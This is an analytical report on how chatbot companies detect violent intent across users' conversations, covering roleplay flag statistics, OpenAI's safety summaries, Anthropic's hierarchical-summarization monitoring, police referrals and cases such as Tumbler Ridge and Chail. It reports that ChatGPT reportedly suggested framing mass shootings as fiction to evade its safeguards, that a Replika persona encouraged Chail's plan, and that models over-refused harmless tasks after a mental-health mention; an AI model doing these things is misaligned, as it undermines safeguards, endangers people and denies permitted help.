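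The character's words can also trigger a flag. In the paper's example of self-harm, a participant asks Walter White, the drug maker from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and White replies in character that he would choose death. The participant had only asked about the plot of a television series, but Deng and colleagues find the exchange concerning because the system couldn't reliably tell roleplay from a real decision.

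The manual check seems to have missed at least one mistake, since the example of harassment is a participant enjoying the phrase "fat cats" in a conversation with a version of Spider-Man.

Participants averaged 16 violence flags each in the week, or more than two a day. At that rate, the developer on OpenAI's forum whose app suspended accounts after three flags would have suspended a typical participant on the second day.

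### More violence in the healthy group

Deng and colleagues used software to sort participants into four groups by their starting scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety. The healthy group had low scores on all three. The researchers treated the other groups as vulnerable to different degrees, including a "comorbid risk" group that scored high on all three.

| Group | People | Message pairs | Flagged for violence | Violence flags per person |
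|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | 9,211 | 13.6% | 21.9 |
| Anxiety-dominant | 12 | 2,421 | 4.3% | 8.8 |
| Mild distress | 10 | 1,661 | 5.1% | 8.4 |
| Comorbid risk | 23 | 4,012 | 5.5% | 9.6 |

The healthy group had by far the highest rate of violence flags. Its members averaged 162 pairs each, fewer than the 166 to 202 in the other groups, so the amount they chatted doesn't explain the higher rate.

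A likelihood ratio shows how misleading a count of violent messages would be as a sign of vulnerability. Across the three vulnerable groups together, 409 of 8,094 pairs had a violence flag, so

*LR* = P(violence flag | vulnerable) / P(violence flag | healthy) = 5.05% / 13.56% ≈ 0.37

In this sample, participants with a violence flag were less likely to be vulnerable. If a company had offered support after every violence flag, three-quarters of the offers would have gone to the healthy group.

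Deng and colleagues suggest that healthy users were probably testing boundaries on purpose. Taste in fiction could also explain the gap, since the healthy group may have picked more characters who lead to violent roleplay, such as warlords from battle manga.

The researchers added up the flags by group, so a few enthusiasts could also account for much of the difference. Suppose ten people in the healthy group had 100 violence flags each. The other 47 would then share 249 flags, a rate of about 3.3%, lower than in any of the vulnerable groups. The typical healthy participant might therefore have been less violent in roleplay than the typical vulnerable one. Even then, a person's flag count would be a poor sign of vulnerability, because the people with the highest counts would all be healthy.

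The three questionnaires used to define "healthy" measure distress that people direct inwards and don't cover anger, grudges or past violence. A cheerful, sociable man who planned to attack his neighbour would have counted as healthy. The result is good evidence against using violent roleplay to find lonely or depressed users, but it doesn't show whether violent roleplay is related to danger to others.

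Depression scores in the group with the most violence flags hardly changed over the two weeks. In the mild-distress and comorbid-risk groups, scores fell during the week of chatting. The paper reports a significant rebound in the mild-distress group after the chats stopped (*p* = 0.040), but the test statistic it gives, *Z* = 1.05, corresponds to a *p* of about 0.29, which would not be significant. That group also had only ten people.

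### Whether the timing of flags is more telling

Because flag counts were a poor guide, Deng and colleagues located the first and last flag of any kind in each day's conversation. On average, the first came between 13% and 46% of the way through, and the last between 51% and 93%. Flags seldom came at the start, which makes sense if stories take time to reach their first fight.

In the healthy group, the stretch between the first and last flag usually covered 40% to 50% of the day's chat. It varied much more in the vulnerable groups. In the anxiety-dominant group, it was more than 60% on the first day and 5% on the seventh. The researchers interpreted the steady pattern as deliberate boundary testing and the irregular one as a sign that risky content was reaching people who hadn't wanted it. They recommend that companies track when flags start, how long they continue and whether they return,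 instead of only counting them.

The number of flags could produce much of this difference by itself. A healthy participant had about 5.6 flags of any kind per day, while those in the vulnerable groups averaged between 1.7 and 2.7. If *n* flags fall at random points in a conversation, the average distance between the first and the last, as a share of the conversation, is

(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

The result is 67% for five flags, 33% for two and zero for one. When people have only one or two flags a day, one extra flag can change the result a great deal, and averaging over 10 or 12 people does little to reduce this effect. A fair test would compare healthy and vulnerable users with the same number of flags.

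The timing data also combine all five kinds of flag, not just those for violence. Timing may still prove useful, but this study doesn't show that irregular flags identify vulnerable or dangerous users.

In the daily totals, which are easier to interpret, violence flags fell from about 11.6% of pairs on the first day to 8.8% on the seventh, and harassment flags fell from 8.0% to 3.8%. Both declines were statistically significant, so a steady rise in violence would have been unusual among these participants. But seven days is too short to show what happens in a relationship over months, and some of the decline may have occurred because the novelty of the characters wore off.

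### A persona that made anger worse

The interviews include one case where roleplay seems to have affected how a user treated other people. Participant P7, a 23-year-old woman who had used Character.AI for several months, vented to a character with a harsh personality. It answered with hostility, and the exchange grew increasingly "toxic". She said this "fueled" her anger and that the character stayed in her head afterwards. She became more likely to answer bluntly when someone had "crossed the line".

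P7 reported blunt replies, but did not report violence or any wish to hurt someone. She also said that talking to a character was calming and that she had become a happier person. One person's account can't show how often venting backfires, but it does show how the persona could matter, because a different character might have given a soothing answer to the same complaint.

An angry exchange may reflect the persona as much as the user, so a reviewer would need to read the character's lines to see who escalated first. The company could also change the persona's behavior, which might help more than flagging the user.

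In the larger study, average mood improved during chats with challenging or antagonistic characters in all four groups, although not all of the increases were statistically reliable. Deng and colleagues nevertheless recommend closer monitoring of users who prefer antagonists or romantic partners. Their mood data support this more strongly for romantic partners, where the comorbid-risk group's average mood fell slightly. But a few minutes of better mood would not rule out the kind of lingering anger that P7 described.

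### Violence flags from people with no known violent intent

None of the four studies measured whether users intended violence or followed them to see whether they later hurt someone. The studies were also too small to be likely to include a user with violent intent. If 1 user in 100,000 had such intent, the assumption used in earlier examples, a random sample of 102 users would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. The actual chance was probably even lower, because a person planning an attack has good reason not to join a study that records their chats.

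The logged chats are more useful as a comparison group, which studies of known attackers lack. If all 102 participants were harmless, an estimated 9.6% of harmless users' exchanges on similar services get a violence flag.

The 9.6% flag rate limits how much moderators can learn from a single flag. Even if every exchange with a dangerous user got a violence flag, the likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.096, or about 10. One flag would then raise the chance that a user is dangerous from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If 20% of dangerous users' exchanges got flags, the ratio would be about 2.

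The 9.6% rate comes from paid Australian volunteers who knew researchers were logging their chats, and it could be very different on another service. A company could measure the rate on its own service, and separately for each character, before deciding how much attention to give a flag.

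## How companies review chats across conversations

Companies that run chatbots have evidence that outside researchers lack, including users' full chat histories and, in a few cases, information from the police about what a user did next. OpenAI has described in some detail how it reviews this evidence. ChatGPT isn't sold as a companion, but some people use it as one, and OpenAI's reviewers, like those at a companion service, have to distinguish real plans from fiction and ordinary anger.

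### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a process that starts with automated detection. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools scan users' messages and behavior for possible violations. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can look harmless alone but be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. It doesn't explain how many chats its systems compare or how far back they go.

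Trained staff then assess each flagged chat or account. They read the surrounding conversation and consider the user's behavior over time, because an automated system can detect a signal without identifying the intent behind it. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for closer review. In Owen's case, this is probably the first time anyone would compare the side door in the thriller with his complaint about Colin, and it would happen only if one of his chats had already been flagged.

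If the staff find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts, and it tries to stop the user from opening new ones. This matters for cross-session review because a new account has no history. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI's post has no figures on how many do or how often they succeed.

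Investigators examine a small share of cases in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Mental-health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user.

### Referral without a stated target, means or time

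OpenAI no longer requires a user to have stated a target, a means and a time before it refers their account to the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the change in a February letter to Canada's AI minister, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without telling the police. O'Leary reasoned that a user may be about to attack someone without ever discussing these details with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the shooter's account under the new criteria.

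The standard itself seems to have changed little. OpenAI's earlier test, as quoted on Michael Geist's blog (2026), also required an imminent and credible risk, specifically of serious physical harm. Reviewers now accept different evidence of such a risk.

The new approach makes sense for fiction. Owen may be harmless even though his thriller has a target, a place and a time, while someone who has already planned an attack on paper might tell a chatbot only how angry he is. A checklist of stated details could pick out Owen and miss the attacker. But the FBI's study of school threats found that specific details are among the better signs of planning, so a company that stops requiring them needs something else to rely on. OpenAI hasn't published the structured criteria its investigators use, so outsiders can't tell how much weight a fictional setting carries.

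The date of the change is also unclear. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, and Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had not answered its questions about the timing. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral. A count of the old cases that now qualified would show how much the new criteria matter, but it would not cover users whom the automated systems had never flagged. O'Leary partly addressed that problem by promising to reassess the systems' detection thresholds periodically.

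### Safety summaries

A human reviewer may read a user's history hours or days after the chat, while the chatbot has to reply within seconds. OpenAI introduced safety summaries to give ChatGPT some of that history. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes them as short, factual notes about safety-relevant parts of earlier chats, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It might then refuse to give certain details, try to calm the user, or suggest something safer.

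ChatGPT's persistent memory is meant to personalize later chats, while a safety summary is meant to contain only facts relevant to a possible danger and to expire after a limited time, which OpenAI doesn't specify. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in forensic psychology, advised on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

Suppose Owen told ChatGPT that he had waited in his car for Colin, and a week later asked how warehouse cameras work. With only "enjoys thrillers" in memory, ChatGPT might treat the question as research for a book. A summary of the earlier chat would give it a reason to be careful. Summaries could counteract the effect of the harmless memories that led models in PS-Bench to excuse harmful requests, though OpenAI doesn't report testing summaries and memories together.

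The system has to identify a fact as relevant while it still has the chat, which is harder with Owen's earlier messages. A short safety summary can preserve a warning sign that is already visible, but it would leave out an ordinary complaint like "Colin took credit for my work again". That remark becomes important only when the villain gets the same name a week later.

Evidence from a chat may remain for a time after the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A reviewer couldn't check a safety summary against the original chat if the summary outlasted it.

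### What the tests of safety summaries measured

OpenAI tested its updates on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. The updates included both the summaries and new training, so the results don't isolate the effect of the summaries.

OpenAI reports only the improvements, not the starting or final rates. It doesn't specify whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. The figures still set an upper limit on the starting rates, because no final rate can exceed 100%. If a starting rate *r* rose by 52% in relative terms, 1.52*r* is at most 100%, so *r* was at most about 66%. If it rose by 52 percentage points, *r* was at most 48%. The last two columns of the table show these limits for each result.

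| Test | Reported improvement | Highest starting rate if relative | Highest starting rate if in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Harm to others, several conversations | 52% | 66% | 48% |
| Suicide and self-harm, several conversations | 39% | 72% | 61% |

Before the updates, then, the model failed at least a third of the tests in which signs of harm to others were spread over several conversations. It could have failed far more, since a rise from 10% to 15.2% is also a 52% improvement and would leave the model failing most of the time. The 16% improvement within long conversations is just as hard to interpret, because the model may already have been good at these cases or they may have been hard to fix.

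The multi-conversation results come from GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Newer models have since overtaken it. The results measure what the chatbot replied, not whether OpenAI identified a dangerous user.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score matters more, because a false report that someone had threatened a colleague would still be highly relevant to safety. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had a trivial error, or that about one in six was entirely wrong and the rest were perfect.

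OpenAI also compared replies in everyday chats with and without this safety context, and found that users had no meaningful preference. This is somewhat reassuring, because in Yildirim's experiment a single sentence about mental health made several models refuse more harmless tasks. But OpenAI doesn't report false-positive rates, such as how often its system writes a summary about a harmless person or how often a summary makes ChatGPT refuse a harmless request. A better test would use harder cases than everyday chats, such as people who write dark fiction and then ask practical questions for their stories.

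### Summarising a user's summaries

A company could also summarise every conversation instead of only the alarming ones. One model condenses each conversation into a note, another condenses all of a user's notes into a report, and the system ranks the reports so that people read the most worrying ones first. This makes a long history short enough for a model to process at once.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed an early form of this method. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic used it to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. They were worried about actions that are harmless individually but harmful in bulk. For example, someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier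 that scores each request on its own can't distinguish between the two.

Their system condenses a request and Claude's response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a note of a few hundred. Each note has a fixed structure that includes the user's apparent intent and any real-world effects. Hundreds of notes fit into a single input, and a model uses them to write a report, usually about one user. The report breaks down what the user has been doing, analyses possible harms, and cites typical interactions so that a person can check its conclusions. The model also assigns the user's activity a level of harm, which determines who gets human attention.

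The instructions describe known harms but also tell the model to flag anything plainly harmful that they leave out. Under this rule, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions didn't specifically cover. Such a rule would be useful for companion chats, because a company can't list every form a real plan might take.

The method seems to have spread since then, but Anthropic has not disclosed using it on companion chats. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published six months later, names two applications: computer use and harmful cyber activity. Sumers and colleagues had also planned to apply it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

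### Lost fiction, invented facts and errors that carry forward

Moving this method from computer use to roleplay would create problems that Anthropic's tests didn't cover. An account that posts the same advertisement five hundred times is acting in the real world, and a summary can describe that plainly. With Owen, a model would have to distinguish his intent from his character's. If the first note shortens "the user's hero plans to ambush a foreman" to "the user plans to ambush a foreman," every later stage treats Owen as the person planning an ambush.

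Summaries can also lose the evidence that makes fiction suspicious. A summary could accurately describe Owen's story as "writes a revenge thriller set in a warehouse" and his other chat as "frustrated with a colleague". Neither note contains the name Colin, so a model that reads only the notes can't connect the story to the colleague. Summaries of companion chats would probably need separate fields for real names, places and dates, as well as a mark for in-character speech.

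Anthropic's staff compared notes on computer use with the original material. They judged 96% of the notes accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. These are good results, but small error rates add up over a long relationship. Suppose that 4% of notes are misleading and that the errors are independent. The chance that a user with *n* notes has at least one misleading note is

1 − 0.96ⁿ

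The chance of at least one error is about 71% for 30 notes and about 98% for 100. Most of the errors would probably be harmless, but if the system ranks users by the most alarming thing in their history, a single invented threat could move someone to the top. If only one chat in a hundred contains the important remark, the chance of missing it depends only on how well the model summarises that chat.

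The main safeguard is letting people check the original text. Anthropic's reviewers first read the report on a user. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model may cite only interactions that support its conclusion. In a user study of summarised speech, *Hierarchical Summarization for Longform Spoken Dialog* (2021) found that people who could open more detailed versions could recover their understanding of 98% of summaries, despite errors.

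This works only for reports that someone opens. If a note leaves out the car park and the system ranks Owen as low risk, no reviewer will look at the original and notice the error. Sumers and colleagues checked the system's rankings against human judgement but published no figures for them. They acknowledged that reports on users are harder to evaluate than notes on single interactions. A company could look for missed cases by also having people read some low-ranked users' chats, though these would be the private conversations of users whom nothing had flagged.

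### Privacy objections and the companies' replies

To review chats across sessions, a company must read, at least by machine, many messages that users never meant anyone else to see. CIGI, a Canadian policy institute, raises this objection in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* The paper considers a proposal to send worrying cases to a public triage agency instead of leaving the decision to companies. The agency might reduce over-reporting, but companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations to find the cases. The agency would also judge fragments of language without knowing the person's circumstances. Longer histories would make the fragments less misleading, but companies would have to read more of each user's conversations.

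Companies mostly respond to privacy objections by saying that they restrict access. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see, has them work in secure systems, and binds them to confidentiality. Anthropic protects summaries with the same access rules as the original text. Sumers and colleagues also argue that summaries reduce how much staff read, since they can go straight to the relevant interactions. These measures protect against nosy employees and careless handling, but the objection remains that a short report on a user's angriest moments exists at all, and that it is easier to search, copy or hand over than months of chat.

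OpenAI has also announced Private Safety Processing, a more private form of safety review. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, it is only for eligible business customers and developers who build on OpenAI's models, and does not cover individual ChatGPT users on free or paid plans.

### Ending chats and pausing accounts

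Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises further changes that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, to begin within weeks. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that the user could misuse. It will also be able to end a chat by itself when the user seems to be fixating on violence or on badly hurting someone. OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after ChatGPT ends several chats for this reason.

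Pausing an account this way is a simple form of cross-session enforcement because it relies on a count of separate conversations. Its value depends on what OpenAI means by "fixating," which the company hasn't defined. If the term meant frequent violent content, many roleplayers would qualify. Participants in Deng and colleagues' study averaged 16 violence flags each in a week, and the healthiest group had the most. Excluding clearly fictional scenes would protect roleplayers, but it would also give someone with a real plan a reason to present it as fiction.

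Anthropic takes a different approach to dangerous conversations. Claude can end some abusive chats, but Anthropic has instructed it not to when a user may be about to harm someone, according to TechYes' *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations*. The two policies don't directly conflict, because one concerns fixation and the other imminent danger. But once a chatbot ends a conversation, it can no longer calm the user down, and the company learns nothing more from that chat.

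Other changes apply regardless of intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks for any user, whatever their reason. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI can apply these rules without working out whether Owen is dangerous, but they also restrict harmless writers.

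Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for pauses. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute had testers discuss suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. This gives some reason to doubt how reliably the violence alerts work, but it is only indirect evidence because the test concerned danger to the user.

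#### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It didn't reveal which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To show that referrals help, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about an arrest in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. OpenAI chose both examples, so they don't show how often referrals are justified.

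The total is small for a service of ChatGPT's size. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users. Even with only 200 million, 200 referrals would be one per million users that quarter. At the assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000, those users would include 2,000 people with violent intent, so 200 referrals could have reached at most a tenth of them. But that rate is invented, and many people with violent intent pose no imminent risk. The total could come from a cautious system that refers only clear cases, or from a poor one that misses most dangerous users and refers many harmless ones.

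OpenAI's transparency figures don't resolve this, because they count requests from governments. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests, or about 14 a quarter. OpenAI therefore made at least 14 times as many referrals of its own in the following quarter, so most urgent contact about dangerous users may now begin with the company instead of the police.

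OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing particular figures. A rise in police referrals would mean little without the number of flags that human reviewers read, the share they dismissed, and what the police found.

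### The prosecutors' letter

Prosecutors in the United States want some of these practices to become standard. On December 3, 2026, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Character.AI and several other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed them, including all five New York City district attorneys. A year earlier, a coalition of state attorneys general had written to 13 companies, including Replika's maker, but by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's description, that letter focused on safety testing, recalls and consumer warnings.

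The prosecutors want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental-health crisis teams. They complain that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. They also want companies to keep chatbots from giving information that would help someone get or build an illegal gun, to publish their firearm policies in one place, and to audit those policies continually.

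The most important proposal for companion services is a "crisis protocol", which a chatbot would switch to when a user expresses an interest in firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent. The user could not undo the switch by calling the conversation roleplay. Without that rule, anyone could try to get around a refusal by adding "it's only a story".

But on a roleplay service, the chatbot has to separate the user's intent from a character's before it can apply the protocol correctly. If it mistakes a gangster's threat for the user's own, the user would most naturally explain that the gangster is fictional, but under the protocol the chatbot would ignore that explanation. One compromise would be to keep the restrictions while a human reviewer checks the earlier chat. If the story had been running for weeks before the threat, the claim of roleplay would be much more believable than if the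 user first made it after a refusal.

### What other companies disclose

Character.AI's published rules describe automated tools, human review and filters in the model, according to ConductAtlas, which archives and analyses company policies. Violations can lead to a ban or a referral to law enforcement, but ConductAtlas notes that the guidelines define no procedure for escalating a case to either outcome. Character.AI's Safety Center mentions moderation without explaining how it works, including whether reviewers connect a user's chats with different characters. This is a significant gap, because a user could write about a revenge plot with one character and complain about a real colleague to another.

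Anthropic discloses more about its methods, but not about how it handles people who may intend violence. It investigates patterns of violations and can warn users or close their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals from January to June 2026. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, but this isn't the error rate for bans, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal and people with a good case may be more likely to appeal. The totals cover every kind of violation, with no separate figures for violence or referrals to the police.

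Anthropic does reserve the right to make such referrals. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes a clause in force since July 2026. It lets Anthropic share personal data with the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Readers can't tell from a clause like this how often the company shares data or what evidence it requires first.

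Google's and Replika's practices are harder to judge. Google's guide to safety settings explains how developers can filter content in their own products, but not how Google reviews Gemini users' chat histories. Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika's replies, which can't show whether anyone at the company later reads a chat or compares it with earlier ones.

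## What reviewers could see before real attacks and arrests

Court records, lawsuits and police statements show some of what companies had on file before a few attacks and arrests. Four cases have enough on the public record to compare. A judge has made findings about the user's intent only in the English case. Much of the other information comes from companies, police forces and lawyers with a stake in how the events are described.

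| Case | Length of the chats | Fiction or persona | Company action beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, 2026 | Two accounts, length unclear | Some requests reportedly framed as fiction | Flag, human review and ban in June 2025, but no referral |
| Chail, England, 2021 | 23 days | Romantic persona | None mentioned in the sentencing remarks |
| Gavalas, United States, 2025 | About two months | Romantic persona, allegedly | Not established |
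| Espírito Santo, Brazil, 2026 | About two months | A kind of diary, according to the police | Referral to the FBI |

### Tumbler Ridge: a flag and a ban, but no referral

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

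An automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. According to O'Leary, the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not tell the police, because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning". According to one of the victims' lawsuits, the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

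The automated flag therefore worked about eight months before the attack, and people read what it had found. The requirement that planning be imminent may have decided the matter. The reviewers could have been right that she was not about to act and still wrong about whether she was dangerous. A test of imminence suits someone who is leaving the house with a weapon much better than it suits a slowly developing plan, because the early warnings of such a plan are vague and the clear ones may leave little time. Banning the account also meant that OpenAI stopped following her, when later chats could have shown whether she was moving towards an attack or away from one.

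OpenAI's threshold for reporting was the only one that applied. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, points out that Canada has no clear law requiring AI companies to report such chats, whereas banks must report suspected money laundering. Giansante also describes a debate inside OpenAI, where some employees thought the messages could lead to real violence and wanted to alert the police.

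The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended a referral, but that executives responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of the public relations and policy team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. No court has yet settled the dispute. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a reviewer could consider a threat credible but not imminent. In both accounts, the failure came after detection, so a more sensitive classifier would not have fixed it.

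OpenAI decided only after the attack that its current criteria would have led to a referral, and it is very hard to judge an old file fairly while knowing about the attack. A fairer test would give threat assessors this file along with those of other accounts banned for violence that month, with names removed and without revealing which user attacked. The result would show whether assessors using the new criteria would refer this account in particular or most of the accounts.

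#### The second account

OpenAI also failed to connect Van Rootselaar's accounts. It already had a system for finding banned users who come back, but the system missed the second account, which the company gave to the police after the attack.

It isn't clear whether anything in the second account ever triggered a flag. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist Mark Follman asked OpenAI this and got no answer. If there was no flag, detection worked on the first account but failed on the second; otherwise, reviewers may have looked at the second account without knowing about the first.

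Fiction may have made that harder. Follman's magazine, Mother Jones, reported that ChatGPT had itself suggested presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to get around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Suppose that she adopted this framing only after the ban. A reviewer who saw only her second account would find violent scenarios of the kind many harmless people write. With both accounts, the reviewer would also see that she had lost the first over gun violence and had then begun to call the same subject fiction. That change would be much stronger evidence than the scenarios themselves, but reviewers could see it only if the company linked the accounts.

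#### What the courts and the inquest may add

The public may soon be able to read many of the chats. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered them released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to keep the chats sealed. The ruling does not decide who was at fault. According to The Canadian Press, Corley said a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems. If the first account contained those statements, the reviewers in June 2025 could have considered them too.

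The logs will show what the reviewers could have read, but probably not what they wrote about it or who made the decision. Records of that would have to come from the lawsuits or an official inquiry. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's demand for documents.

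It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police might have visited the house and found nothing they could act on, or they might have found the guns. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI wants the lawsuits moved because much of the evidence about causes is in British Columbia, along with the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials involved. This argument is convenient for a defendant, but a chat log can't show what those people knew.

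In March, the province's chief coroner, Baidwan, ordered a public inquest. It will examine how the mental-health and public-safety systems work together and how the attacker got the guns, according to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026). JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* adds that it will consider AI's role. Baidwan announced the inquest without setting a date.

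### Chail and the persona that knew his plan

The clearest companion-chatbot case dates from Christmas Day 2021, when a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including making threats to kill. Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

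Chail joined Replika on December 2 and created a persona called Sarai. The remarks quote enough of the chats to compare them with what he was doing elsewhere.

| Date in 2021 | In the chat | Outside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before December | No chat yet | He forms the plan, applies for police and military jobs, and buys the crossbow |
| December 5 | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin and asks if she still loves him | |
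| December 9 | Sarai raises roleplay and suggests a romantic one | |
| December 11 | He mentions a preparation and expects to die | He has bought further equipment that month |
| December 17 | He names the Queen as his target | |
| December 21–22 | He asks about acting earlier, and Sarai reassures him | He records a video about the plan and books a train ticket |
| December 24 | He expects to die the next day | He is already in Windsor |

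On a service full of fiction, the December 5 message would mean very little, because many harmless users play assassins. The December 17 message names a real, living person, so a rule like JanitorAI's ban on targeting real individuals would cover it, and a reviewer would not need weeks of history to notice it. The history would still have helped a reviewer judge whether he meant it, because a stated purpose, a preparation and a changing date had appeared separately over several days. But Hilliard quoted extracts from much longer conversations, so the pattern would have been harder to find in the full record.

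Chail told his family that he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, and wrote in his journal that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai. For about three weeks, the chats on the company's servers were probably the plainest account of the plan that he had shared with anyone. The sentencing remarks mention no flag, review or warning by Replika's maker, but they concern Chail's guilt and state of mind, so the omission doesn't prove that there was none.

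#### The plan came before the persona

Hilliard found that Chail had conceived of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, months before he downloaded the app and before he became psychotic, so the dates don't support the idea that roleplay gradually became real. The chats covered only the last three weeks of the plan. A detector that looks for a drift from harmless fiction to violent intent might have found little, because he called himself an assassin on his fourth day on the app.

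Moderation rules usually distinguish people who write fiction from people who mean to act, but Chail meant to act partly because he had come to believe the fiction in his chats. Hilliard found that by Christmas Day he had lost touch with reality and believed that Sarai was an entity he would rejoin after death. When Chail called himself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*, a moderator could reasonably have taken this for a fan's roleplay.

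Three psychiatrists who had interviewed or treated Chail disagreed about his state of mind. One thought he still knew he was talking to an AI, and saw very little sign of psychosis in the chats. Another thought he had progressively lost contact with reality. The court heard six days of psychiatric evidence. A moderator with a transcript could not expect to settle the question, but wouldn't have to, because Chail's words made the plan to kill clear enough whatever the diagnosis.

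#### Encouragement and a reason to stop

Some of Sarai's replies encouraged Chail and others discouraged him. A psychiatrist who treated Chail thought his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist, who disagreed with the treating doctors on much else, thought its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

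Yet on December 11, when Chail expected to die, Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave up the plan because of it. Hilliard accepted this explanation, although it came from Chail himself. If Replika had closed his account on December 5, he would have received neither that reply nor the reassurance of December 22, and we can't tell from one case which loss would have mattered more.

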